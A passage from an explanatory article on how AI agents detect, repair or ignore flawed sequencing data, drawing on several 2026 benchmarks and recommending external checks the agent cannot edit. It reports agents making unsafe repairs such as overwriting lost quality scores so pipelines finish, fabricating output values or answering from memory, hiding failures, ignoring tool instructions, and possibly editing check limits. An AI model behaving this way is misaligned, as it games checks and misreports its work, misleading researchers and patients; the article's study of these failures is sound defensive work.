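Agents can also introduce silent errors when the data is sound. Another task combines a genetic study with models that predict gene activity from a person's variants. The two sources name variants differently, so the agent has to convert the names before joining the data. On the version without a trap, Opus 5 and Sol each matched about 19,000 variants, but GLM-5.2 and GPT-4.1 each returned a complete table based on no usable variants. Printing the number of matched variants would have revealed the error.

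### Recovering labels from the data

An agent can check a label only if it can work out the correct label from the data. Two other benchmarks test this skill by scrambling or removing labels and asking the agent to recover the correct ones.

CompBioBench, from Genentech and Roche, has 100 tasks, some with altered labels and others with synthetic or modified data. Each has one correct answer. According to *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*, agents started with almost no software and had to fetch the tools and data they needed. These are the published scores, for models from spring 2026:

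| Agent | All questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 49% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 78% | – |

Later scores will need to be interpreted with some care, because Genentech warns on its *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* that people have posted solutions online, where an agent with internet access could find them. The tasks also use fairly little data. The input files in *CompBioBench v1* (2026) total 12 GB, or 120 MB per question on average, while the raw reads of one human genome can take up tens of gigabytes.

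BioMysteryBench is closer to the problem of swapped samples. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that experts wrote about real data, mostly raw or lightly processed sequencing data. One asks which samples come from a person's mother and father. Others ask which organ some cells came from, or which gene the researchers had switched off. The experts had to show that each answer could be verified from the data. At least one human expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23.

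Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives current scores, as of November 5, 2026:

| Model | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.1% | $2.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.6% | $0.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | $1.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.3% | $2.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.3% | $3.29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.3% | $5.71 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.6% | $0.79 |

The scores are averages of three runs. Astra scored 79.3%, and Vals AI counts 56 wrong attempts for it, which implies 270 attempts, or 90 questions per run instead of 99. The gap between first and fifth place is then only five attempts, so the order of the top models means little.

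In one hard question, agents received 12 samples and had to identify two genes whose activity researchers had reduced. Four samples came from cells with the first gene reduced, four from cells with the second reduced, and four were controls. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time, and Muse Spark 1.2 accepted a weak match and named the wrong genes. Opus 5 inspected the FASTQ files, measured gene activity, picked candidates and verified them against the reads. Measuring gene activity can also check sample labels, because a gene with reduced activity should have lower counts in the samples labeled with its name.

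An agent that solves a problem once may not solve it again. Anthropic had each model try every question five times. Of the human-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right at least four times. For questions that no expert solved, the share was 44%. That model is now several releases old, but repeating a difficult identification is still an easy precaution, and an answer that changes between runs shouldn't be used to decide whose sample it is.

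### Confident answers and false alarms

Vals AI found that when models got a BioMysteryBench question wrong, they overwhelmingly answered with confidence, although OpenAI's models were somewhat more likely to express uncertainty. This seems at odds with DISCERN, where some of the same models doubted most of the sound data. The difference may come from the questions, since agents seem to give the kind of answer they are asked for. Asking which organ a sample came from implies that there is an answer, while asking for a list of issues implies that there may be some.

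If so, it may be better to hide the label and ask the agent to identify the sex, species or tissue from the data than to ask it whether the label is right. A script could then compare the answer with the record. If the agent is right 80% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong, about 21% of the mismatches would be real errors, compared with 6% of the flags in the earlier calculation. Agents should be more accurate on simple properties such as sex, since BioMysteryBench questions are meant to be difficult. The comparison is rough because neither benchmark tests this arrangement.

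### Comparing prompted and unprompted runs

The agent in the BioAgent Bench runs, which nobody had asked to inspect the data, missed three of ten planted faults. In DISCERN, agents missed 1.4%. It's tempting to credit the request to inspect, but the two tests differ in almost everything else:

| | BioAgent Bench | DISCERN, first level |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Run an analysis | Assess the data |
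| Model | Probably GPT-5.2 | Eight models, most of them newer |
| Data | Mostly raw reads | Mostly processed tables |
| Attempts on altered data | 10 | 512 |
| Clean controls for false alarms | None | 8 |

Fa and colleagues also designed their suite to resemble software engineering benchmarks more than tests of biological data analysis, so the agent had to finish a pipeline, whereas an agent in DISCERN could spend all its steps inspecting the data.

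GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5.2, noticed something in at least 63 of its 71 tasks, since all eight models together missed only eight faults. But it diagnosed the fault correctly and took suitable action in only 11. This suggests that asking even an older model to inspect data is enough to make it raise an alarm, while finding the right cause takes a better model. The evidence is weak because GPT-4.1 also did badly on the clean controls, and some of its alarms may have had nothing to do with the planted fault.

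BioMysteryBench and CompBioBench provide even less evidence about unprompted behaviour. An agent that can identify a child's parents from DNA has the skill to catch a scrambled family table. But in those benchmarks the agent knows from the question that a label is missing, whereas in an ordinary analysis nothing signals that a label is wrong. The agent in the cystic fibrosis task continued even though it had a table that contradicted its instructions.

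Researchers could test the effect of an inspection request directly by giving one model the same faulty files and sound copies of them twice, once asking it to run the analysis and once asking it to inspect the data first. If the inspection request raised the alarm rate equally for sound and faulty files, it would have made the agent more suspicious but no better at telling them apart.

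## Deciding whether to stop, repair or continue

Once an agent has found a flaw, it still has to choose what to do about it. The agent that Fa and colleagues tested recognised ruined reads in six tasks and carried on in at least four of them. Stopping at every flaw would be a bad rule too, because many flaws are easy to fix or make no difference to the analysis. These four steps, taken in order, deal with most cases:

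1. Look for another copy of the true data. If there is one, replace the faulty file and start again.
2. If there is no copy, ask whether the flaw affects the question. If it doesn't, continue, and report the flaw with the results.
3. If it does, ask whether the study still works without the affected samples. If so, drop them and report that.
4. If none of this is possible, stop.

A copy means the same reads from the same sample, such as the laboratory's original file. The published *E. coli* genome that one agent downloaded was not a copy of the ancestor's reads. An agent can test a supposed copy by comparing its read names and sequences with those still readable in the damaged file. If the laboratory supplied a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) and the new download's checksum matches it, the download is complete.

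The second step needs a reason that somebody can test, such as "Salmon doesn't use quality scores", rather than a guess like "the effect is probably minor". The analyst can test the claim about Salmon by taking a sound sample, setting its quality scores to zero and checking that the counts stay the same, apart from small differences between runs.

Dropping a sample does more harm in a small study. If a study has six treated samples and six controls, the smallest difference that an ordinary t-test can detect grows by about 6% when one sample is lost, compared with 28% if there are only three in each group. Some samples can't be dropped at all. A search for variants that a child inherited from both parents needs samples from both parents, and a tumour is hard to interpret without the patient's blood. The agent should also decide what to drop before it sees the results, or it may keep whichever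 set of samples gives the stronger effect.

An agent that stops should not write a results table, because a reader can mistake an empty or partial table for a finding. It should instead leave a short note with the file's name, the measurement that ruled the file out, the command that produced the measurement, and what the agent would need to continue. The agent should leave any decision to overrule the stop to a person.

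### Safe and unsafe repairs

An unsafe repair lets the pipeline finish while the data stay invalid. Rebuilding a genome index is safe because it doesn't change the reads. A repair that does change the data needs a source for the new values. If an analyst knows that an old file stores its quality scores with 64 added instead of 33, subtracting 31 from each character code is safe because each new value is calculated from the old one.

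Overwriting zeros with 30s is different, because an agent would write the same 30s whether the lost scores had been excellent or terrible.

Here is what that does to a variant call. Suppose 20 reads cover a position where the reference has an A. Sixteen reads show A and four show G. Either the person has two As and the four Gs are errors, or the person has one A and one G. In a simplified version of a variant caller's calculation, a base with error probability e has a chance of e/3 of being misread as one particular other base. The probability of seeing these reads is then a product over all 20 bases:

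- If the person is AA, each A contributes 1 − e and each G contributes e/3.
- If the person is AG, every base contributes ½(1 − e) + ½(e/3).

If the original scores were 30 for the As and 10 for the Gs, the AG explanation fits the reads only 0.59 times as well as AA. The caller also allows for how rare such variants are, about 1 in 1,000 positions. That brings the odds to about 1,700 to 1 against a variant, so the caller correctly reports nothing.

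| Scores in the file | How well AG fits, relative to AA | Odds after allowing for rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original (As 30, Gs 10) | 0.59 | 1,700 to 1 against a variant |
| All overwritten with 30 | 77 million | 77,000 to 1 for a variant |
| All overwritten with 25 | 780,000 | 780 to 1 for a variant |

With every score set to 30, the same reads produce a false variant called with high confidence. The last row shows a more careful version of this repair. An analyst could align the reads, find that 0.3% of bases disagree with the reference at positions where people rarely vary, and give every base the matching score of 25. That score comes from the data, but it is an average, and the caller needs scores that show these four Gs were less reliable than the bases around them.

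The zeroed file would have given an empty variant list, which an alert reader might question, but the overwritten file gives a list of normal length. The overwritten file also passes the usual checks. FastQC draws a perfect quality plot, and because every score is now "?" (a quality of 30), the file looks exactly like one in the SRA Lite format, where a 30 does reflect the original scores.

Replacing Ns with the reference base is just as bad, but it hides real variants instead of creating false ones. Suppose 30 reads cover a position where the person has one variant copy, and masking has turned 27 of the 30 bases into Ns. On average, 1.5 of the remaining three bases show the variant. Filling in the 27 Ns with the reference base leaves the variant in 5% of reads instead of 50%, and a variant caller would normally treat it as error.

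Whether a repair is safe can depend on where reads are missing. If the second file of a pair is shorter, cutting the first to the same length makes the read counts agree, but it keeps the pairs intact only if the missing reads were all at the end. If they were scattered through the file, like the 813 empty reads that fastq-dump rejected, most pairs stay mismatched, and the read counts no longer reveal the problem. Matching the two files by read name is safe in both cases.

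An agent can also loosen a setting instead of changing the data. Lowering Salmon's ten-fragment minimum, for instance, could produce a count matrix for thousands of genes from only three fragments. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* lists changing a threshold after an empty output among the decisions that agents add to an analysis. It argues that the ability to make such a change doesn't give an agent the authority to do so.

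### Four flaws, step by step

| Flaw | Possible source of the true data | Continue without it if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| File cut off early | A new download, or the laboratory's server | Enough reads remain for this question | Drop the sample or stop |
| Zero scores, intact bases | The original FASTQ, or the SRA's full-score version | No program in the pipeline uses the scores | Drop the sample or stop |
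| 90% of bases masked | The unmasked file, with permission | The masked reads don't matter to the question | Drop the sample or stop |
| Suspected sample swap | Genotypes from a separate sample of each donor | Someone has shown that the swap can't change the answer | Stop until someone knows how far it extends |

**A cut-off file.** An Illumina FASTQ file that has lost half its reads still covers the whole genome, only more thinly. Whether that is enough depends on the question. Suppose coverage falls from 30 reads per position to 15, and the caller needs at least four reads that show a variant. If the variant is on one of the two chromosomes, each read has a 50% chance of showing it. The caller then misses about 4 such variants in a million at 30 reads, and 1.8% at 15 reads. A person has around three million of them, so the number missed goes from about 13 to about 53,000. (Real coverage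 is uneven, which makes both figures worse.)

A variant that the caller finds in the remaining reads is still good evidence. So if the agent is checking whether the patient carries any of a list of mutations, it could continue and report any it finds. If it finds none, it couldn't report that the patient has none.

If truncation has removed the last chromosomes from a sorted alignment file, an agent could still run a search limited to the cystic fibrosis gene, which is on chromosome 7.

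When a file's quality scores are zero, the agent should first check that the bases are intact. In ordinary human Illumina data, well under 1% of aligned bases differ from the reference. If 5% differ, something has damaged the sequences as well. If the bases are intact and the task is to count reads per gene, Salmon can run on the unchanged file, as long as fastp's quality filter is off. If the task is to call variants and nobody has the original scores, the agent has to exclude the sample.

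**Heavily masked reads.** No program can work out what the masked bases were. The choice between stopping, repairing and continuing matters mainly when the masking was deliberate. If someone masked the human reads in a stool sample to protect the patient, a study of the patient's gut bacteria doesn't need those reads. Because the masking protects the patient, an agent shouldn't look for the unmasked copy without asking.

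When a sample swap is suspected, the reads are fine, but the correct labels need to be recovered. Dropping only the samples whose sex doesn't match their label is not enough, because this check misses swaps between people of the same sex.

Counting the mismatches helps to narrow down the cause. When samples are mixed up within a dataset, the number of men's samples with women's labels has to equal the number of women's samples with men's labels. If a study has one mismatch, or three in one direction and none in the other, a mix-up inside the dataset can't be the whole explanation. Someone recorded the wrong sex, or a sample came from outside the dataset. A swap would produce equal numbers, so equal numbers are a reason to compare the genotypes of every sample in the batch. If the results go back to individual patients, the agent should stop at the first mismatch.

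### How often models make unsafe repairs

The most direct test of this choice is *FlowBench* (Kurjan and Cribbs, June 2026), a preprint that covers 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One part gave the models a pipeline with a planted fault. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, a blog post about the work by acribbs, gives three examples: a truncated FASTQ file, an empty input file, and paired reads sent to a command for single reads. An agent can easily fix the last by changing the command, but it can't fix an empty file unless there is another copy. Where a fault had no fix, only a refusal counted as safe.

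| Model | Unsafe repairs of unfixable faults |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% |
| o4-mini | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% |
| o3 | 50% |

Opus 4.7 refused in 75% of cases. The other 25% may have been fixes that didn't work, since they were neither refusals nor unsafe repairs.

acribbs doesn't give the number of trials behind these percentages, but it was probably small. Each test ran three times, and 75%, 50% and 42% are what 9, 6 and 5 out of 12 come to, which would fit four unfixable faults with three runs each. If so, a single run separates 42% from 50%, and no unsafe repairs in 12 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 24% (a 95% Wilson interval). A rate of 50% could really be anything from 25% to 75%. The gap between Opus 4.7 and o3 is probably real, but these figures can't rank the four models that made unsafe repairs.

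All five models are also out of date. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and OpenAI and Google have released at least one newer generation. The results are good evidence that capable models can make unsafe repairs, but only a weak guide to how often current models do.

*FlowBench* also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were among the worst at recognising unfixable faults. Their age could explain some of this, since OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini about a year before Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 can also reason at length.

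In another part of the benchmark, the models answered questions about finished analyses, and every model declined all the questions that the evidence could not answer. A model that declines unanswerable questions may still "fix" an unfixable file, so asking an agent a few such questions is a poor way to find out whether it will stop a pipeline.

An agent that swaps tools to get round an error may choose an unsuitable replacement. Most models planned the workflow almost perfectly when the request named the tools, but each model chose a suitable set in just 44% to 57% of cases when given only the biological goal. Replacing a failing program mid-run requires the same kind of choice.

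### Asking the agent to try again

A common remedy is to tell the agent that its work failed a check and have it try again. Kurjan and Cribbs tested this on workflow plans, using a harness whose parts they could switch on and off. *FlowAgent*, a 2025 preprint, had introduced the harness as a system for automating workflows. When a validator rejected a plan and the model revised it in the same conversation, the plans' structural completeness fell by 23.7 percentage points, while the share that met the grading criteria stayed about the same.

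Two other changes worked much better. The first had the model lay out its plan as a graph showing which steps depend on others, and without it completeness fell to zero. The second had the model check once for anything missing. With both changes, completeness rose by 30.3 points to 100%.

These figures describe plans, so they don't show that retries make the handling of damaged data worse. They also don't show why retries made the plans worse. The rejected plan stays in the model's context, and one guess is that it influences the next plan, much as faulty scores kept influencing an agent in the drug experiment after Yi and colleagues had replaced the file.

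*OmicsBench*, by contrast, reports higher scores when agents could retry a failed answer up to twice. The gain was 0.09 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the authors treat as an upper bound on how much the feedback helped. The benchmark records the best attempt, so a retry can't lower a score, and on multiple-choice questions the agents also tended to guess their way through the options.

When damaged data fails a check, just telling the agent to try again is risky because the agent could pass by editing the file. For example, if the check rejects any file with an average quality score below 20, the agent could pass it by changing every score to 30. The harness should instead send the agent back to search for a true copy, and it shouldn't let the agent pass the check by editing the file.

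Repeated retries are a useful warning sign. *BixBench3* gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies. Loops of near-identical retries were 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring runs as in all runs, and none of the 65 highest-scoring runs had one. Hard tasks probably cause both the loops and the low scores, so stopping the loops early might save money without improving the result.

### Noticing a flaw without changing the analysis

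Some agents in DISCERN and GeneBench-Pro mentioned a problem but carried on without repairing it. From the models' own accounts of their reasoning in GeneBench-Pro, Li and Ho concluded that stronger models are mainly better at turning a clue into a correction, and not much better at noticing clues.

An agent can notice an ancestry swap and still get the estimate wrong. Suppose a person's record lists European ancestry, but their DNA groups them with the East Asian participants. The agent might remark on the mismatch while plotting the data, then adjust for ancestry using the recorded label. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) quotes Lex Flagel, one of the scientists who reviewed the problems, as saying that most agents seemed to fail on data discrepancies of this kind because they weren't cautious enough.

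The latest published scores are from June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode. At the lowest setting it solved fewer than 10%, which is a good reason to avoid low reasoning settings when an agent has to judge data. OpenAI thought models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year and has released newer models since, so the current figure is probably higher.

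A reviewer can check whether the agent acted on the flaws it reported. Each flaw should have changed a later command. If the agent reports that sample 7 has the wrong label, the comparison that follows should either leave that sample out, using 11 samples instead of 12, or use a corrected label and give its source.

### Made-up values and misread inputs

An agent that can't complete an analysis may also invent the output. In *BixBench3*, a language model reviewed all 260 runs and found made-up values more often in the lowest-scoring ones. The instructions required each agent to disclose failed commands, partial outputs and fallback methods in a separate file, but an agent that conceals a failure can leave it out of that file too.

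*OmicsBench*, where Grok 4.3 stood out for fabrication, also counts answers written from memory. Among the failed attempts it grouped by how they went wrong, half of Grok's were answers written without opening the data or by relying on its earlier answers, compared with at most 7% for every other agent. Answers from memory are easy to miss because they contain the genes a textbook would list for the tissue or disease being studied.

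These are shares of classified failures, so they don't show what fraction of all results an agent fabricates. Both benchmarks also classify misread inputs, but they give the rates only in charts. The most common error in *OmicsBench* was submitting far too many or too few results, which accounted for 25% to 71% of classified failures, depending on the agent.

Neither benchmark used deliberately damaged data. The agents invented values even though the real ones were available, usually because the analysis was hard or their tools had failed. They would probably do so more often when the reads are unusable, but these studies didn't measure that.

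### What a debugging agent responds to

Some systems include a separate agent for fixing errors. *BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four agents. The first plans the analysis, the second writes and runs the commands, the third debugs, and the fourth checks that each output is complete and in the right format.

The debugging agent responds to non-zero exit codes, recognisable errors in the logs, and missing or empty outputs. It then looks up advice on the program that failed, changes the command and runs it again. Su and colleagues leave users to diagnose malformed biological inputs and unexpected distributions in the data, because these problems often give no clear signal while a program runs and are difficult even for experts.

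Within those limits, the system works well. In five runs of an RNA analysis, the full system finished every time, while a version without the debugging agent never got as far as counting reads. Across 49 tasks, the full system completed 47 and a single agent with the same reference material completed 24. All of these tests used o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. But a task counted as completed if it ran to the end. Su and colleagues compared only a few outputs with analyses done by hand. Those agreed closely, and the inputs were sound.

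This system would not detect a FASTQ file with zeroed quality scores. The variant caller reports no error, and its output isn't empty because it contains a header, so nothing triggers the debugging agent. The format check would probably pass too. A pair of files that crashed BWA-MEM would trigger the agent, but the agent would then try to make the command succeed, and an unsafe repair can also do that.

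Su and colleagues saw a milder case in their own tests. One step produced a gene list that mixed gene symbols with mouse and human identifiers, but the next step was meant to take only NCBI's numerical identifiers. The workflow completed every step, but the final result was unreliable.

AutoBA, an earlier system, has a similar limit. It automatically diagnoses and corrects its code when execution fails, but this won't help when a program finishes normally and gives a wrong result. Corpas and colleagues write that the repair addresses silent failure, although it responds only to failed executions, which are not silent.

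### Why agents carry on

The lack of an error message is the best-tested explanation for overlooked flaws. But *AgentCheck*, the experiment behind it, used general tools, so applying its result to a full sequencing pipeline is still an assumption. The explanation also doesn't cover unsafe repairs. In *FlowBench*, models had an error to work from, but they treated the error itself as the problem and proposed changes that made the failing run exit cleanly.

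Instructions to finish the task probably contribute, and many agents receive them. The *BixBench3* prompt begins by telling the agent to "Complete the entire task and produce the requested output files." The stricter *OmicsBench* prompt tells the agent not to ask for clarification, to commit to its best answer, and not to write "uncertain" where the task asks for a value. An agent with unusable data could hardly follow that prompt and be honest in its answer file. Cyrillus Tan, another GeneBench-Pro reviewer, told OpenAI that wording can greatly affect which analyses seem permissible.

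None of these benchmarks compares the same agent with and without such an instruction, so the size of the effect is conjecture. Differences between the models must also matter, because *FlowBench* ran its models on a shared harness and their rates of unsafe repair still ranged from 0% to 50%.

Scoring by completion may be one reason agents continue when they should stop. *BixBench3* gives a missing file zero, so an agent that invents a file can't score lower than one that honestly leaves it out, and might score higher. *OmicsBench* also gives zero to an agent that describes its answer without writing the file. Training on rewards like these carries the same risk as training on BioAgent Bench's completion rate. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies here tests it. Testing it would mean training two copies of a model, one with credit for justified stops and one without, and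 then giving both the same unfixable files.

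## Checks outside the model and decisions left to people

An agent that is trying to finish an analysis shouldn't decide whether its own input is good enough. Ordinary software can do much of this checking, because counting Ns or comparing two checksums takes no judgement. An external check is a fixed test of this kind that the agent can't skip or change.

The table lists five groups of checks in the order they are run on a sample. The first two need only the raw files, so work on a ruined sample can stop before anyone pays to align it.

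| Check | Catches | Misses | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum and file format | Incomplete or altered copies, broken records | Damage that happened before the laboratory computed the checksum | Download again, then ask the laboratory |
| Ns, quality scores and read counts | Masking, lost scores, missing reads, unequal pairs | Wrong labels, scores overwritten with plausible values | Look for a true copy, otherwise hold the sample |
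| Mapping rate and species | Wrong species, heavy contamination | Wrong person, closely related species | Hold the sample and identify the species |
| Identity and sex | Most swaps between people, some mixtures | Identical twins, and same-sex swaps if there is no genotype to compare | Stop the batch and ask a person |
| Plausibility of the final table | Empty or constant results, failed joins, reversed signs | Errors that leave normal-looking numbers | Withhold the table and trace the cause |

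### Setting the thresholds

Comparing checksums requires no threshold, since they either match or they don't. But recompressing the same reads with another program can change the file's checksum without changing any bases. A laboratory that expects this can also record a checksum of the uncompressed text.

The limit on Ns can be based on the analysis. If a share p of the bases are Ns, spread evenly, (1 − p)ᵏ of the k-mers contain no N. To keep a share t of the k-mers, p can be at most 1 − t^(1/k). An RNA analysis that uses Salmon with k = 31 and needs 90% of its k-mers can therefore have at most 0.34% Ns. BWA-MEM tolerates more, but every N also removes a base that the variant caller needs, so the required coverage is a better guide for DNA.

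The minimum number of reads is the coverage times the target length, divided by the read length. A human genome of 3.1 billion bases at 30 reads per position needs 620 million reads of 150 bases. A test covering 30 million bases at 100 reads per position needs 20 million such reads, or about 29 million if only 70% land on the target. In RNA sequencing, coverage varies between genes, so the minimum depends on the least active gene that matters. A gene that supplies one read in a million gets about 20 reads out of 20 million, but only about 5 out of 5 million.

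Limits on mapping rates are harder to derive, and past samples are the best guide. Suppose a laboratory has n good samples from one assay and sets the limit at the lowest mapping rate among them. If the next sample is also good and comes from the same process, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of falling below the limit, so 99 past samples give a false-alarm rate of 1%. This only works if the past samples were all good, because one mouse sample mislabelled as human would lower the limit for human samples to its own rate. Each tissue and laboratory method also needs its own limit, since 5% human reads may be fine in a stool sample but would be a serious problem in a blood genome.

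For genotypes, the number of positions matters as much as the threshold. Take the earlier example, in which both versions of a base are equally common at every position. Two unrelated people then match at 3/8 of positions and two full siblings at 19/32, while two samples from one person should match almost everywhere. A threshold of 80% seems to separate these cases comfortably:

| Positions compared | Chance that a sibling passes | Chance that an unrelated person passes |
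|---|---|---|
| 96 | About 1 in 85,000 | Negligible |
| 20 | About 1 in 22 | About 1 in 8,000 |

RNA reads cover only active genes, so an RNA sample may have far fewer usable positions than DNA from the same donor. The check should fail when there are too few positions, even if they all match.

The final table needs checks that depend on the type of result. A drug study can include a gene whose response is already known, to catch reversed labels. Any analysis that joins two tables should report how many rows matched. In DISCERN, some agents returned a complete table based on no usable variants, which this count would have exposed.

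A list of human variants can be checked by its ratio of transitions to transversions. Transitions are changes between A and G or between C and T, and transversions are all other single-base changes. There are twice as many possible transversions, so purely random errors would give a ratio of 0.5. Real variants across a human genome give about 2.1. If 20% of the calls are random errors, the ratio falls to about 1.6. This check may catch a file that FastQC would pass because someone has overwritten its bad quality scores with good ones. Exome tests, which read only the protein-coding parts of genes, normally give a higher ratio and need a separate limit.

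### A check that blocks the next step

This pseudocode covers the first two groups of checks for an RNA assay:

```
limits   = read("blood_rna_limits_v3")   # read-only for the agent
expected = read("laboratory_manifest")   # read-only for the agent
m        = measure(sample.files)         # computed from the files

require m.checksums == expected[sample]   else "files have changed"
require m.reads_1   == m.reads_2          else "unequal pairs"
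require m.reads_1   >= limits.min_pairs   else "too few reads"
require m.share_N   <= limits.max_N       else "too many Ns"
require m.share_Q20 >= limits.min_Q20     else "low quality scores"

if any requirement failed:
    write the failures to the record
    exit with code 1                      # alignment never starts
write a pass record with checksums, measurements and limits version
start alignment
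```

Here is the result for two invented samples. Sample A is sound. Someone masked 10% of the bases in sample B before the laboratory computed its checksum, but left the quality scores unchanged.

| Measurement | Limit | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Match | Match | Match |
| Read pairs | At least 15 million, equal in both files | 21.3 million, equal | 20.9 million, equal |
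| Share of Ns | At most 0.3% | 0.02% | **10.0%** |
| Bases scoring 20 or more | At least 90% | 97% | 96% |
| Result | | Alignment starts | Exit code 1, "too many Ns" |

Sample B passes every check except the N limit. Without that limit, Salmon would have received the file and could have produced a plausible count matrix.

The wording of a check can also determine whether it catches an empty file. An empty file has no Ns and no bases, so its share of Ns is zero divided by zero. In several programming languages, the result is a special value for which every ordinary comparison is false. The check "fail if the share is above 0.3%" would therefore pass the empty file, while "require the share to be at most 0.3%" would reject it.

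### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit the limits file, it can treat a failed check like any other error and change the limit until the check passes. In FlowBench, some models made unsafe repairs while working to get a failing run to exit without an error.

Suppose 5% of files are bad, and the check stops 95% of the bad files and 1% of the good ones. About 1 in 380 of the files that pass is then bad. If the agent can edit the check's limit and does so to let half of the failing files through, about 1 in 37 of the files that pass is bad, and the records look the same in both cases.

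Even if the limits file is protected, the agent could edit the reads or start the aligner directly. The raw files should therefore be read-only, and the check should run under a separate account. The program that starts the aligner should do so only if there is a pass record whose checksums match the files to be aligned. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* recommends reporting such controls individually (read-only storage, lists of allowed commands, separate credentials) instead of just calling a system secure.

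The agent can still help write the check. Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, recommends using AI to draft tests for mismatched sample labels, missing metadata, inconsistent reference genomes and malformed sequencing files. A person then has to verify these tests, since they can be wrong or incomplete. Auslander wants researchers to verify every line of AI-written code, which is a lot of work for an agent's whole analysis but easy for a 15-line check.

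A fixed limit will sometimes stop good data, such as an SRA Lite file that reaches a check designed for full quality scores. The agent should be able to object and attach its evidence. If the person responsible agrees, they can test revised limits on a few stored samples that should pass and a few that should fail, then save the limits as a new version.

Running checks locally also protects patients' privacy. When a command prints reads, the harness normally sends them to the model, which may run on another company's servers. Auslander advises against giving raw sequences or clinical data to outside models without explicit authorisation. A local check can keep the reads where they are and send the model only a few numbers, such as the share of Ns.

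### A fixed tool for fetching virus sequences

A study of virus databases shows that the same approach can replace part of the agent's own work. Researchers often begin by downloading sequences from NCBI Virus, a public website whose filters are hard to reproduce in a script. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 realistic requests, such as one for Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa from 2020 to 2025, and found the right number of sequences for each by hand. Six agents attempted every request three times, first in their own way and then with instructions to use gget virus, a tool that applies the website's filters the same way every time.

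| Agent | Exact count, own method | Exact count, with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

An incomplete set of sequences can still produce a plausible result. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), a post published by Anthropic, describes a request for Ebola sequences from the first half of 2014. The right answer was 266 sequences, but Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in its three runs. A family tree built from the correct set dates the outbreak's common ancestor to January 2014. The set of 106 contained no sequences from Guinea, and its tree looked believable but moved the date to April. One of the smaller sets put the ancestor in 1922, an error that is easier to notice.

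Some of the difficulty comes from the database. Three influenza sequences from Korea had an empty location field and "Asia" as their region, and Korea appeared only in the virus's name. The website and gget virus also search the name, but an agent that filters by the location field misses all three.

These results are strong evidence for using fixed tools when a task has one right answer, though they probably overstate the benefit for current models. GPT-5.5 gained only 8 percentage points, and newer models may gain less. Luebbert thinks the benefit could eventually approach zero, but argues that agents shouldn't have to work out a routine download from scratch each time. The scoring also compares only the number of sequences, so 266 wrong sequences would count as correct.

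The remaining mistakes show why an instruction is weaker than a block. The most common was filtering the tool's correct output again, incorrectly. GPT-5.2-pro also ignored the instruction and used another route in 25 of its 360 runs, or 7%. An agent that ignored an instruction to check its reads that often would let through about 1 in 14 bad files even if the check were perfect. A prompt can't guarantee that a check runs, though *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) may be right to call good prompts a primary way to reduce risk before verification.

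### Galaxy's tools and custom code

Giving an agent a large collection of established tools helps much less. Galaxy is a web platform with thousands of bioinformatics tools. Qiu and colleagues had four models attempt each of 160 tasks three times with Galaxy and three times by writing their own code. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | Tasks | With Galaxy | Own code |
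|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the averages are 87.9% and 87.4%. The largest difference, on WorkflowBench, is about four runs out of 120. Those 120 runs cover only ten tasks, which Qiu and colleagues took from Galaxy's own workflows.

This is consistent with the virus study, because gget virus performs one operation correctly, including the unusual cases that agents get wrong, while Galaxy leaves the agent to choose the tools and settings. Agents often got the same answer with different tools. They also wrote small tools inside Galaxy in roughly 30% to 40% of tasks, so the two conditions were less different than they sound.

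In one task, most agents struggled to find the outlier among ten sequence files, partly because they couldn't think of a useful analysis to run. A fixed check avoids that problem by running the same comparison on every file, without anyone having to think of it. Galaxy's thousands of reliable tools don't solve the problem, but its interface does let a scientist see what the agent ran.

### BaseCamp's split between tools and decisions

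*BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for DNA sequencing that separates computation from judgement. Established programs, such as BWA for alignment and GATK or DeepVariant for variant calling, do all the sequence analysis. Six agents choose the programs and settings, interpret the output and decide what needs a person's attention. The models run locally, so no sequencing data leaves the institution.

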